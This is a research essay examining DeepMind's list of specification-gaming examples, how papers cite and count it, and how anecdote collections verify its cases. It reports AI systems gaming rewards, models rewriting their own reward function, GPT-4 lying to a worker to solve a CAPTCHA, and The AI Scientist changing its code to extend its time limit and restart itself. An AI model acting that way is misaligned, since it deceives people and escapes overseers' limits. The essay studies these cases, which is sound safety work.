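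The wrong year matters more, because a reader could conclude that DeepMind defined specification gaming after ChatGPT appeared, and perhaps with chatbots in mind. The sentence in McKee-Reid and colleagues' background section also cites a 2022 paper by Pan and colleagues, which would then seem to be the earlier of the two. McKee-Reid and colleagues may have used the year of access instead of the year of publication, since their bibliography gives 12 September 2024 as the date they read the post. Because the citation names only DeepMind as the author, anyone searching for papers that cite Krakovna will also miss it. These errors don't affect the definition, and the link leads to the right page.

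Zhao and colleagues' description of the "catalogued" cases needs checking against both the list and the post. It fits the list, if a little loosely. Program synthesis means automatically generating a program from a description of what it should do, such as a set of tests. GenProg repairs existing programs, but it also searches for code that will pass a test. The description leaves out the list's evolved creatures, but Zhao and colleagues don't claim that it is complete.

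Zhao and colleagues cite the blog post, but the description doesn't fit it, because none of the examples in the post's text involves writing or repairing a program. A reader who checks the reference may decide that the claim is false, or may follow the post's link to the list and find GenProg there. In a paper on coding agents, it would be better to cite the list for this claim, and better still to add the original report on GenProg.

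### Calling the post "the most comprehensive treatment"

This phrase from Parris would suit the list better than the post, which is only an accessible introduction. By 2026 Skalse and colleagues had published a formal theory and Pan and colleagues had published experiments, but Parris's eight references include neither. A reader who trusted the phrase could stop at a 2020 blog post and miss most of the research since.

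Parris's bibliography also makes the post look more formal. It gives the post a preprint number whose first digits stand for September 2020, although DeepMind published it as a web page in April 2020. It lists *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a conference paper, while Malmqvist correctly lists it as a 2016 preprint.

The overstatement would matter less if Parris only needed a definition. But the paper goes on to argue that a problem it calls semantic reward collapse is distinct from specification gaming. Human feedback covers many aspects of an answer, such as accuracy, formatting and willingness to admit uncertainty. Training often combines them into one number:

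R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where each f scores one aspect and each w is the weight given to it. If a false statement and an honest admission of uncertainty both cost the chatbot one point, R is the same in both cases. Training might then discourage the admission as strongly as the falsehood.

Parris describes specification gaming as a gap between the stated and intended objectives, which people typically address by refining the objective. Addressing semantic reward collapse, by contrast, might require developers to keep different kinds of feedback separate throughout training.

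In their post, Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming more broadly, counting inaccurate human feedback and a badly learned reward model among its causes. By that definition, a reward that lumps different complaints together looks like another way to specify a task badly, so the contrast with specification gaming is weaker than the paper suggests. Parris may still have identified a cause that deserves separate study, and presents the idea as an untested hypothesis.

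### Citations that fit the source

*CheatBench* has the most careful of these citations. Phan and colleagues credit the post, along with *AI Safety Gridworlds*, with "demonstrations in reinforcement-learning environments" that turned an earlier theoretical warning into a concrete concern. They cite separate work for sycophancy in chatbots and for recent incidents involving agents. Their bibliography has the right date and all nine authors. The post mostly reports demonstrations by other people, but crediting it for them hardly changes what a reader would believe.

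Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues divide their evidence similarly. They cite the post when they introduce the term and when they discuss reinforcement-learning agents during training. Their paragraph on deployment cites studies of language models instead. The phrase "during training" is their own description of the old examples, but it's fair, and it keeps readers from taking those examples as evidence about deployed models.

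Despite their mistakes, McKee-Reid and colleagues credit the boat to OpenAI and the sliding walker to Code Bullet's video, so readers can find the original source for each behaviour. Malmqvist also lists OpenAI's article on the boat separately from the post.

Some papers label the source well. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* names all nine of the blog post's authors and gives its month of publication. The entry in *Building to the Test* ends with "DeepMind blog post, April 2020", so a reader can see that the source is informal and older than the coding agents in the paper.

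## The list used as data: counted, classified and copied

Some authors use the list's entries as data, as well as citing it. Hadshar (2023) did this in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, written for the research group AI Impacts, which asks whether future AI systems might acquire the wrong goals and seek power. Hadshar reviewed the literature, interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI (and none who are sceptical of it), and built a new database of evidence.

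### Counting the entries

Hadshar describes the list as a database of "over 70 examples" and notes that most of the clear ones come from toy environments like CoastRunners. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems have gamed their objectives many times, mostly in toy environments but sometimes in deployment.
2. Something similar happens in economics, education and healthcare when a measure becomes a target, and mathematical models predict it under certain assumptions.
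3. So future AI systems will game their specifications to some degree. The evidence for this is strong.
4. None of the known cases was a catastrophe, so it remains unclear whether gaming could become serious enough to pose an existential risk.

The third step seems sound, because it needs only a handful of well-documented cases in different settings, and the list has more than enough. Hadshar also quotes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which argued in 2016 that reward hacking turns up in so many domains that it may be a deep and general problem. That argument depends on the variety of cases, so it would work almost as well with 30 as with 70.

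The number of entries on the list depends on how contributors divided up their stories. The copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* stored in April 2024 has 62 entries, which name 52 original sources. Karl Sims's evolved creatures from 1994 take up three rows, one for clapping body parts together to get free energy, one for falling over to gain speed, and one for twitching. But a single row covers four tricks from OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, including surfing on boxes and removing ramps from the play area. Counting each source once would give 52 examples, while giving each hide-and-seek trick its own row would give 65.

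The footnote with the count refers readers to both the list and Hadshar's new database, but the two aren't independent evidence. According to the methods section, the database "draws significantly" on the list.

The first step is weaker for deployed systems. Hadshar cites the blog post for examples "both in toy environments and in deployment", although none of the post's worked cases comes from a deployed system. The 62-entry copy doesn't help much, because it has no column for whether anyone was using the system. Its clearest deployed case is the video game Elite Dangerous, whose computer-controlled opponents started crafting overpowered weapons. The description gives the cause as "some form of networking issue", so it may have been an ordinary software fault.

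Hadshar gives a better example from elsewhere. Developers trained a healthcare screening system to predict the cost of patients' care. Because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients, whose access to care is worse, the system rated them as less sick than White patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. This fits the 2020 definition, since the system did what its developers specified but not what they wanted. It probably isn't the kind of clear hack Krakovna collects, because the system found no loophole, and the 62-entry copy doesn't include it. So the evidence from deployment relies on a broader idea of gaming than the list does.

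Hadshar is more cautious about false statements by language models. The cited sources cover Meta's Galactica and two incidents with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, all of which are among the newer examples in the list's fuller copy. Krakovna, who curates the list, told Hadshar in an interview that it takes "a bit of a judgment call" to say whether such cases are gaming or a simple lack of ability.

She also estimated that her own thinking about AI risk rests perhaps 60% on theoretical and conceptual arguments and 40% on empirical examples, though she added that she was "pulling this out of the air a little bit".

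The list provides little evidence for the fourth step. Hadshar points out that a misspecified goal could cause large-scale harm only if it were subtle enough for people to deploy the system anyway, and then diverged extremely from what they wanted. An entry reaches the list because somebody noticed the behaviour and found it striking. This process is most likely to miss subtle failures, so their absence from the list is only weak reassurance. For signs that the problem might get worse, Hadshar instead cites experiments, including 2022 work by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents diverged further from the intended goal, sometimes very suddenly.

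### A review that scored experiments instead

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) took almost the opposite approach in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, selecting 19 recent studies and grading the quality of each. The studies concern eight properties, including reward hacking, that could help an AI system escape its developers' control.

Three of the authors independently scored each study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it claims to measure, content validity is whether it covers all of that property, and external validity is whether the result would carry over to real use. The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided.

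Their finding on reward hacking comes from two experiments. Bondarenko and colleagues' study, which reported specification gaming in reasoning models, scored "reasonable" for construct validity and "caution" for the other two criteria. Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that became easier to game, and found that the models went on to rewrite their own reward function in under 1% of trials. Further training didn't eliminate this behaviour. The study scored "caution" on all three criteria. Since both results were positive, the overall judgement was "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not its probability.

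The raters all agreed on four of the six scores behind the judgement on reward hacking. On the construct validity of Bondarenko and colleagues' study, two chose "reasonable" and one chose "insufficient". If one of the two had switched to "insufficient", the study would have dropped to "speculative", because the rules give that label to any study with an "insufficient" score. The judgement would have stayed the same, since the other study would still support it. But when the authors checked the judgement with a stricter set of scores, it fell to "speculative", while a more generous set left it unchanged.

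Across all 75 scores, the raters were unanimous on 45, split two to one on 29 and chose three different options once. A unanimous score means that every pair of raters agreed, and a two-to-one split means that one pair in three did. The average agreement between pairs is therefore (45 + 29/3)/75, or about 0.729. But 78.7% of all the ratings were "caution", so raters who picked at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 0.642 of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure, asks how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

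κ = (0.729 − 0.642) / (1 − 0.642) ≈ 0.24.

That kappa is low, but Uuk and colleagues argue that kappa is misleading when one category dominates, and they report 0.67 on another measure that is less sensitive to this. Readers can use either figure to judge how much the scores depend on who gave them. Nobody has published anything comparable for the decisions about what belongs on Krakovna's list.

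"Strong" in the 2023 review and "weakly plausible" in the 2026 one describe different claims, though they sound contradictory. Hadshar claims that AI systems of some kind will game their objectives to some degree. Uuk and colleagues ask about a property of general-purpose AI systems that is relevant to losing control of them. They more or less grant that models can hack rewards, and say the open question is whether models would do so under natural conditions, without special training or prompting. Their studies also cover only systems available up to mid-2025.

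### Why the 2026 assessment leaves the list out

Uuk and colleagues cite neither the list nor the blog post, and they don't explain why. They thank Krakovna for her input, so they probably knew about both. Their selection rules suggest some likely reasons, which have little to do with whether the entries are true:

- They looked for recent empirical studies, and most entries in the 62-entry copy describe systems from before 2020.
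- They mostly excluded blog posts, studies of a single model and studies with too little detail to assess. A typical entry is a sentence or two about one system.
- They left out studies that didn't explicitly discuss a connection to loss of control.

Uuk and colleagues gave priority to work that had influenced discussion of AI safety, a rule that would have favoured the list. They admit that this probably biases their selection towards striking positive results, since null results attract less attention. The list has the same bias. Uuk and colleagues can at least argue that theirs works against their conclusion, because they found the evidence weak despite it.

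They also published their scoring rules so that others could apply them to further studies. The boat race involved one agent in one game, under conditions quite unlike the use of a general-purpose system, so under these rules its external validity would probably be "insufficient" and the study "speculative". When studies are combined, a property is speculative if every study of it is, so sixty cases like the boat race would get the same label as one.

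This scoring method seems too harsh on the list if the question is whether gaming happens in many kinds of system, because it gives no weight to variety, which Hadshar's argument depends on. The harsh verdict is much more reasonable for a claim about how current chatbots and agents behave in use, because another example of an evolved creature wouldn't make that claim any more likely.

### Sorting the entries by cause

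Krakovna has used the list for research as well as outreach, mainly to clarify the difference between reward gaming and reward tampering. In her LessWrong review, she applied this distinction only to the boat race and Q*bert examples, and asked readers to suggest ways to categorise the list.

It seems that nobody has taken this up systematically. Web searches in October 2026 found no paper or post that codes the whole list by cause, domain or type of failure, so there are no coding rules to examine and no figures for agreement between coders. Several works offer categories that someone could use:

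- Dharna and colleagues divide their own anecdotes, which are a separate collection, into flawed rewards and insufficiently constrained environments. The distinction is practical, because the first calls for a new reward and the second for fixing bugs or adding constraints. They call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", since the reward and the environment together specify the task.
- *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) borrows the blog post's broad meaning of "specification" and describes several ways in which a designer can get one wrong. It illustrates them with language agents and doesn't sort the list's entries.
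- *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) has six categories: specification gaming, reward tampering, proxy optimisation, objective misalignment, exploitation patterns and wireheading. It also gives "specification gaming" as another name for reward hacking as a whole, so one term covers both the entire subject and a sixth of it.

The choice of scheme makes a difference even for famous cases. The table applies the definitions to two of them.

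| Scheme | Boat race | Q*bert's blinking platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Krakovna's LessWrong review | Reward gaming | Reward tampering |
| Krakovna and colleagues, 2020 | Faulty shaping reward | Simulator bug, separate from tampering |
| Dharna and colleagues | Flawed reward | Insufficiently constrained environment |
| *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* | Specification gaming or proxy optimisation | Exploitation patterns |

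The schemes broadly agree that the two cases differ, but they disagree about whether Q*bert counts as tampering.

A reader of Krakovna's original announcement suggested another approach, which was to use the list to study the ways in which Goodhart's law can operate. This is the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it for control. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that appeared six days before the list, names four ways in which a proxy can fail under pressure. Suppose that U is the proxy and V is what the designer really wants:

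- In the regressional type, U equals V plus some error. Picking the case with the highest U tends to pick one with a large error as well as a high V.
- In the extremal type, U and V go together over the usual range but separate at extreme values.
- In the causal type, the system raises U by a route that does nothing for V.
- In the adversarial type, another agent with its own goal exploits the designer's reliance on U.

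Some entries are easy to classify. GenProg's second entry in the list, for example, is a fairly pure causal case. A test compared a program's output with a file of correct answers, and GenProg deleted the file and made the program output nothing, so the two matched.

The boat race is harder to classify. It looks extremal because, for ordinary players, a high score probably does go with getting round the course, and the link breaks only when an agent pushes the score very high. But it also looks causal, because hitting the same targets over and over raises the score without making progress. Two careful coders could disagree here without either making a mistake, so anyone coding the list would first need to write a rule for such cases.

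A keyword search cannot replace coding the entries. The word "bug" or "bugs" appears in nine descriptions in the 62-entry copy. In one, it appears in a caution that the reappearing key in Montezuma's Revenge may not be a bug. Another describes the text generator, where the bug was in the reward and not in a simulator. The search also misses three examples that exploit faulty physics, because their descriptions use other words: an evolved aircraft-landing program that exploited overflow errors in its simulator, a search for carbon structures that placed all the atoms on top of each other, and creatures that sank into the floor to get free energy.

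### Copying the list

The April 2024 copy consists of a file called examples.csv and a short README. The README gives the blog post's definition and the file's source URL, but no version number or download date.

Somebody probably downloaded the file in 2022 or later, though the README doesn't include the date. The file's most recent source is from 2021, but its top row links to a related collection of goal misgeneralisation examples, which Hadshar dates to 2022.

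Copying the list into a plain text format also makes its entries easy to miscount. The file has 74 lines, but software that reads the format properly finds only 62 entries. Two of the other lines are headings, and ten come from line breaks inside cells, such as those in the hide-and-seek description, which spreads its four tricks over several lines.

The copy doesn't change when Krakovna adds, corrects or removes an entry. The caution about Montezuma's Revenge links to a Hacker News discussion and seems to have been added after a reader raised a doubt. A copy made before such a note was added would still present the case as a straightforward exploit. Its users couldn't tell that it was out of date, because the copy doesn't record which version of the list it reproduces.

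However, a copy lets people check the list as it was when the copy was made. Hadshar's bibliography gives the address of the live spreadsheet with the year 2020, so readers who follow it now will see the current entries, which may differ from those Hadshar counted in 2023. With a dated copy, they could quickly confirm the figure.

The fuller copy on GitHub has headings such as "Intended Goal", which help researchers by making the supposed mismatch explicit. But somebody has to decide what the designer intended, and that isn't always in the sources.

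### What a research dataset would need

The list serves well as a directory of cases, but statistical work would require several things that it mostly lacks.

| Requirement | Why it matters | Does the list have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion rule | Others can make the same decisions about what to include | Partly: a definition and a limit to clear hacks, applied by one curator |
| Version | Others can check a count or reuse the same entries | Not in the 62-entry copy |
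| Sampling frame | It is clear which projects could have supplied a case | No: entries come from earlier collections and volunteers |
| Labels | Others can compare causes or domains | Partly: descriptive titles, and some structure in the fuller copy |
| Negative cases | It is possible to compare gaming with its absence | No |

A sampling frame is the full set of things from which a researcher draws a sample. For the list, it might be every reinforcement-learning paper from a given year or every entry in a particular competition. The list has no sampling frame, so researchers can't use it to calculate rates or make comparisons. Evolved creatures and Atari games fill many rows, but this quite likely has more to do with who contributed than with which systems are most prone to gaming, since many of the rows came from Lehman and colleagues' collection.

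Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. Krakovna could publish a dated copy each year with a note of what changed, and two people could label 70 or so entries in a few days, using written rules and reporting how often they agreed. Labels would be useful even without a sampling frame, because a researcher looking for simulator bugs could then find every one on the list.

People don't submit stories about agents that did as their designers intended, so researchers have to produce these negative cases themselves by running many agents on the same tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) does this with machine-learning tasks that contain optional shortcuts, and compares runs in which agents took the shortcuts with runs in which they didn't. *RH-Detect* (2026) instead combines parts of eleven public datasets, keeping their labels and a record of where each example came from.

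## Collections of first-hand accounts that check the stories

Dates and labels would make the list easier to use, but they can't show that the events in it happened. Each entry is a short summary of a report, and whoever wrote the report may not have seen the event either. Two collections, from 2018 and 2026, are meant to address this with accounts from the researchers who ran the systems. Such accounts are useful because one of the best-known stories in machine learning seems to have no witness.

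### The neural network and the tanks

In a common version of the story, the US Army wants a neural network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and train the network on half of each set. It classifies the other half perfectly, but when the Pentagon tries it on new photographs, it does no better than chance. The researchers photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. Testing on the other half couldn't reveal this because those photographs had the same flaw.

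*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by Gwern Branwen, compares versions of the tank story that go back to 1992 and differ in almost every detail. Depending on the version, the network has to tell tanks from forest, American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood cutouts. It instead learns to detect the weather, the time of day, or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. Several tellers admit that the story may be apocryphal, but a computing textbook presents it as a real US military project.

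Branwen and several others searched for more than five years without finding a primary source for the story. Branwen concludes that it is "definitely not real as usually told" and probably grew out of a question that Edward Fredkin asked at an AI conference in the 1960s. Fredkin was speculating about some early neural network research, which then became secret, and nobody followed up on his question. According to Branwen, the researchers had built their training set in a way that avoided the problem.

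The lack of a witness is weak evidence against the story on its own, since military research may leave few public traces. The contradictions show that most versions must be wrong, but one could still be right. Branwen's point about the training set is stronger, though it depends on Fredkin's question being the true origin. *Detecting Tanks*, a separate search for the source, at first considered a widely reused set of images as a candidate, but ruled it out because a 1992 text already called the story a "legend".

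The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told the tank story in a 2011 video, just after a similar one that he had witnessed. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron, an early kind of neural network, to tell chorales by Bach from chorales by music students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that the two sets had different notes in a bottom corner of the page. The friend checked and agreed that the perceptron was using this difference. Minsky's memory wasn't perfect, since he first said the left corner and then corrected himself to the right, but he could describe what he saw and did. He said only that the tank story happened at "one of our research institutions".

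A true report can also quickly become a false story. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that used snow to tell wolves from dogs, to see whether people would notice the fault. Branwen found an article from the following year that presents this as a network that had simply learned the wrong thing. A list entry based on that article would wrongly record the fault as an accident.

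### Asking researchers in evolutionary computation

Researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms had also been swapping stories by word of mouth. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected these stories from the people involved for *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32, covering the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author. The preprint came out in 2018 and the journal version in 2020.

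"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" gives three reasons why stories of digital evolution surprising researchers are rarely published. Many scientists think surprise is too subjective for a paper, the surprising behaviour often has nothing to do with the research question, and papers usually report only the final, successful experiments.

Peter Krcah's jumping creatures show how much a paper could leave out. Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that jumped, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some scored well because they were tall towers that never moved. Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. This produced creatures that scored nearly ten times better but still didn't jump. They had a heavy "head" on a long pole, and they kicked off, fell head first and swung the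 foot of the pole into the air.

Krakovna drew on the collection when she started DeepMind's list, but only some of the anecdotes were suitable. Lehman and colleagues sort them into four groups: badly specified goals, exploited bugs, valid solutions that went beyond what the experimenter expected, and similarities to biology. Most examples of specification gaming fall into the first two.

For many of the entries she took from it, a witness put their name to the account. The co-authors include Karl Sims, who evolved the falling and twitching creatures, and Robert Feldt, whose simulated aircraft landed by means of an overflow error. This is much better than hearsay, but the quality varies:

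- William Punch is a co-author and tells the story of the carbon atoms that all ended up at the same point. The account cites no publication and doesn't name the physicists, who ended the collaboration after a second failure. The collection may be the only source for this case, and it gives only one side.
- Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's developers, is also a co-author. But it was MIT Lincoln Labs that was evaluating GenProg when it produced the empty list, so Weimer may have been passing on what other people saw.
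- Adrian Thompson, who evolved a circuit that worked only at the temperature of his laboratory, isn't a co-author. His case comes from a published paper.

Lehman and colleagues call the collection "fact-checked". They explain how they invited and selected the anecdotes but don't describe any procedure for checking them. They seem to have relied mainly on getting each story from someone who took part in it and naming that person as a coauthor.

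### The 2026 sequel

Lehman and Clune extended the idea to the rest of machine learning in *AI Finds A Way*, which appeared in August 2026. The paper points out that people usually pass these stories on orally, so nobody knows how much of them is true. Lehman and Clune asked for anecdotes through their own networks and on social media, and approached some researchers directly. They asked anyone who knew a story but had not run the experiment to say who could give a first-hand account.

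This time contributors did not become co-authors, because that arrangement had caused "many challenges" in the first collection. The call promised them a chance to read the paper before final publication. The acknowledgements thank 31 people for submitting anecdotes. The "over 100 researchers" in the abstract are the people behind the work, not all of whom gave first-hand accounts.

Dharna and colleagues say they aimed to verify the historical accuracy of the anecdotes. Their supplement names a source for each of the 26 and labels 16 as new. It doesn't record how anyone checked them, so readers have to work this out from the anecdotes themselves.

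| Kind of anecdote | Number | What the account rests on |
|---|---|---|
| New, with a quotation | 10 | The words of someone involved in the project |
| New, without a quotation | 6 | A retelling by the collection's authors |
| From the public record | 10 | Interviews, blog posts, papers and a tweet |

Dharna and colleagues may well have had good first-hand information for the six new anecdotes without a quotation, but readers can't tell which details came from a contributor and which from a published paper. For the public cases, they contacted the original researchers "in some cases" to clarify or add details, but they don't say which ones.

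In 2023, news reports described how GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and lied about being a robot. Dharna and colleagues checked these reports against the technical report from the group that ran the test. The group's researchers had suggested hiring a worker, supplied the account and carried out the model's actions on the web by hand. The model itself came up with the lie that the user had a vision impairment.

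Even so, their discussion section later describes the model as "claiming to be a blind human", which is stronger than what the model wrote. They also retell a case from the 2018 collection in which digital organisms stopped replicating whenever they were in a test environment. That collection credits the discovery to Charles Ofria, but the sequel credits it to "Wilke et al.", after a paper that Ofria co-wrote. Both slips are minor, but they occurred in a paper meant to get such stories right, so less careful retellings probably contain worse ones.

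### What the sequel adds to the list's own cases

At least four of the anecdotes in *AI Finds A Way* are also on DeepMind's list.

| Case | Source given in the supplement | New testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race | OpenAI's blog post | None |
| Robot hand | OpenAI's blog post | None |
| Hide-and-seek | OpenAI's blog post and Jeff Clune | Perhaps some details, not marked |
| CycleGAN | "New" | None quoted |

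For the boat race and the robot hand, the collection reprints passages that OpenAI had already published and adds commentary. The passages are first-hand accounts by the researchers who did the work, but they were available before the list existed. Because they are reprints, they can't independently confirm OpenAI's original accounts.

The hide-and-seek account includes an early version of the game in which the play area had no edges. The hiding team learned to grab a wall and run backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues write that the penalty was added "presumably as an extra backup", which suggests that they were guessing at the reason and hadn't asked. The supplement doesn't explain how Clune knew about the case or which details he provided.

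CycleGAN is a system that learns to convert images from one style to another and back. It turned aerial photographs into street maps and then had to reconstruct the photographs from the maps. A street map leaves out most of the detail in a photograph, so the system hid that detail in the map as a faint pattern that people couldn't see. For example, it restored the black dots on a white roof from a patch of map that looked plain grey. Casey Chu and colleagues had published these results in 2017. The acknowledgements credit Chu with submitting an anecdote, which is probably why the supplement counts the case as new, but the text doesn't quote Chu and cites the 2017 paper throughout.

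So the sequel gives readers little help in checking the list for these four cases. Most of its new first-hand accounts are about other systems.

### The StarCraft agents

One of the new accounts comes from Mikayel Samvelyan, who led work on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the computer game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit in an army, and the agents have to coordinate their attacks to win. To help them learn, the designers rewarded them for any damage they did to an enemy's hit points or shield.

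Some enemies belonged to the Protoss, a race whose shields recharge. Samvelyan reports that the agents learned to exploit this by repeatedly letting a Protoss unit's shield recover and attacking it again, instead of killing the unit when they could.

For example, suppose an enemy has 100 hit points and a 50-point shield, and each point of damage earns a reward of 1. Killing the enemy straight away earns 150. Knocking out the shield ten times, waiting each time for it to grow back, earns 500, and the enemy can still be attacked for more.

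The fault is the same as in the list's bicycle entry. The agents earned points when a shield went down and lost nothing when it came back up. If the designers had subtracted a point for every point of shield that recovered, a full cycle of damage and recovery would have earned nothing.

Jakob Foerster, who worked on the same project, describes a different failure. In an experiment without the extra rewards for damage, rewards were rising, so the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw the agents running outside the area where the learning system controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in computer player then took over, and it was fairly good at winning. Foerster's first-hand account is valuable because a graph of the rewards would have looked like success.

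These accounts also have gaps. Neither man says how many training runs went wrong, or in which battles. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents broke out of the simulator after the designers had fixed the shield problem. That sequence appears in neither quotation, and Foerster places the escape in "the first experiments" without the extra rewards. Both versions can be true if those experiments came later in the project.

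### How far to trust the witnesses

Researchers who report that they designed a reward badly are admitting a mistake, which makes them more believable than if they were reporting a success. But this argument has limits, because researchers also had reasons to tell these stories. The stories are entertaining, and people who contributed a good enough one to the 2018 collection became co-authors.

The delay between the events and the accounts matters more. Sims's creatures date from 1994, 24 years before the first collection, and Samvelyan's account appeared seven years after the StarCraft paper. People probably remember the main event after that long, especially if they have told the story often, but retelling can also simplify the details.

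Memories of being surprised are harder to judge. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about hindsight bias, the tendency to think a result was predictable once you know it, and ask them not to be too hard on the experimenters. They also argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. That's true at the time, but years later experimenters may misremember what they expected.

A report of surprise is easier to trust if the researcher had a specific expectation. The physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments with entangled photons, and gave it enough equipment for two pairs of photons with three possible states each. Krenn therefore expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement. A week later the program had found a design with 10, using a technique Krenn hadn't known about. This was a discovery, not gaming, but the calculation shows why Krenn was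 surprised, and other physicists can check it.

Both collections were also made by asking for surprises and picking the best ones. Lehman and colleagues call theirs a "greatest hits" collection, and they used just over a third of the submissions. Like the list, the collections can't show how often such surprises happen. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers in the field about how often they are surprised, which would at least include people with nothing dramatic to report.

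Witnesses are also better at saying what a system did than why. In one anecdote, a program called the adversary disturbs the joints of a simulated robot while two agents take turns controlling it. The adversary's reward is the score of one agent, the antagonist, minus the score of the other, the protagonist. The researchers observed that the adversary seemed to push much harder against the protagonist, which widened the gap. According to the anecdote's title, the agents "learned to collude", but that is partly a guess, because the researchers never fully worked out how the adversary could tell the two apart. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been visiting different situations, and that the antagonist "might even" have returned to ones the adversary recognised.

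Finally, the 2026 collection isn't a check by outsiders. Krakovna curates the list and co-wrote the collection, while Lehman and Clune organised the earlier collection that supplied many of the list's entries. They know the cases and the people well, which probably helped them get good accounts. But they had already relied on many of these stories, so they may have been less likely to doubt them than an outsider would be.

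Some of the contributors were also writing about their own work. Clune and Cong Lu, another of the collection's authors, helped build The AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research by itself. The account of how it tried to get round its time limit comes from its developers, including Lu. The collection prints the changes that the system made to its own code, so readers don't have to rely on anyone's memory. One change raises the limit from two hours to four, and another makes the program restart itself.

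## Tracing entries back to their original sources

The copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* stored in April 2024 links each of its 62 entries to an original source. Comparing the list's short descriptions with these sources can catch the small mistakes that even careful collectors of first-hand accounts make. Sorting the links shows what kind of evidence the list relies on. Following eight entries from their sources to later retellings shows how a story changes as people repeat it.

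### What the entries link to

The tally below sorts each entry by where its "original source link" leads, whatever title or author appears beside it. Preprints count as papers.

| Where the link leads | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 40 | Lego stacking |
| Laboratory's blog | 7 | Boat race |
| Personal website | 4 | Road Runner |
| Video | 3 | Sliding walker |
| Journalism | 3 | Elite Dangerous |
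| Social media or forum comment | 2 | Roomba |
| Code issue | 1 | An arm that moved the table instead of the block |
| Slides | 1 | A Go program that passed forever |
| Company page | 1 | A pancake-tossing robot |

Papers therefore make up 65% of the entries, though a different rule would reclassify a few. The entries for the robot hand, Road Runner and one Pong case give a paper's title but link to a blog post about it. Counting them as papers would raise the total number of papers to 43. Both GenProg entries link to the same file, which may be slides from a talk, and excluding them would lower the total to 38.

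Of the 40 entries that link to papers, 12 credit Lehman and colleagues' 2018 collection and two more use it as their original source. Together, these 14 make up 23% of the whole list. Lehman and colleagues made their collection because researchers rarely publish surprising behavior like this in their experiments, so some of these entries may link to a paper about the experiment that never mentions what went wrong.

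Other features of the list make checking easier. In the copy, 28 entries link to a video or image, and a dozen quote at least a full sentence from someone else's account. At least eight credit one of the people who did the work, so those cases probably came to the list directly from someone involved.

Krakovna also seems to have been wary of hearsay. Irpan (2018) passes on three stories from conversations and a talk:

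- An agent learning to navigate a room walked out of bounds on purpose, because a quick end with no reward was better than a long run of penalties.
- A simulated arm had to reach a point defined relative to a table. It slammed the table until it fell over, which brought the point to the arm.
- A simulated hand got a bonus for picking up a hammer, so it picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail.

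Irpan says these accounts are second-hand and that he hadn't seen videos. None of the accounts is in the 62-entry copy. The two entries that credit him, on Lego stacking and an evolved circuit, both link to papers.

Some of the eight entries discussed below are famous and others have an odd-looking source, so they are not a random sample and probably contain more problems than the rest of the list.

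### The Lego block

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Rewarding only the finished stack didn't work, so they added rewards for partial progress. In one published version, each time step earned 0.125 if the fingers were close to the first brick, 0.25 if that brick was at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 if the bricks were stacked.

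The researchers ran into several failures while designing these rewards. Sometimes the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Sometimes it held on to the brick because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. It also sometimes flipped the brick over, because the researchers had calculated the grasping reward from "the wrong reference point on the brick". The paper gives no more detail about the flip but refers readers to a video of it.

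Later versions are more specific, and they don't agree.

| Account | What earned the reward |
|---|---|
| Popov and colleagues | Grasping, measured from the wrong point on the brick |
| Irpan | The height of the brick's bottom face |
| The list | Getting the bottom face above a threshold |
| The 2020 blog post | The height of the bottom face "when it is not touching the block" |

Irpan was the first to mention the brick's bottom face. He doesn't say how he knew, and may have worked it out from the video or heard it from someone involved. The detail is plausible, because turning a brick over puts its bottom face on top. The list combines Irpan's detail with the threshold from the paper, and is probably the most accurate retelling.

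The condition in Krakovna and colleagues' version is hard to interpret, but "it" presumably means the robot. If so, the condition changes the problem. Suppose both bricks have height h. The red brick's original bottom face is then at height h whether the brick is sitting on the blue one or lying upside down on the table. If the arm has let go in both cases, stacking and flipping earn the same reward, and flipping is far easier.

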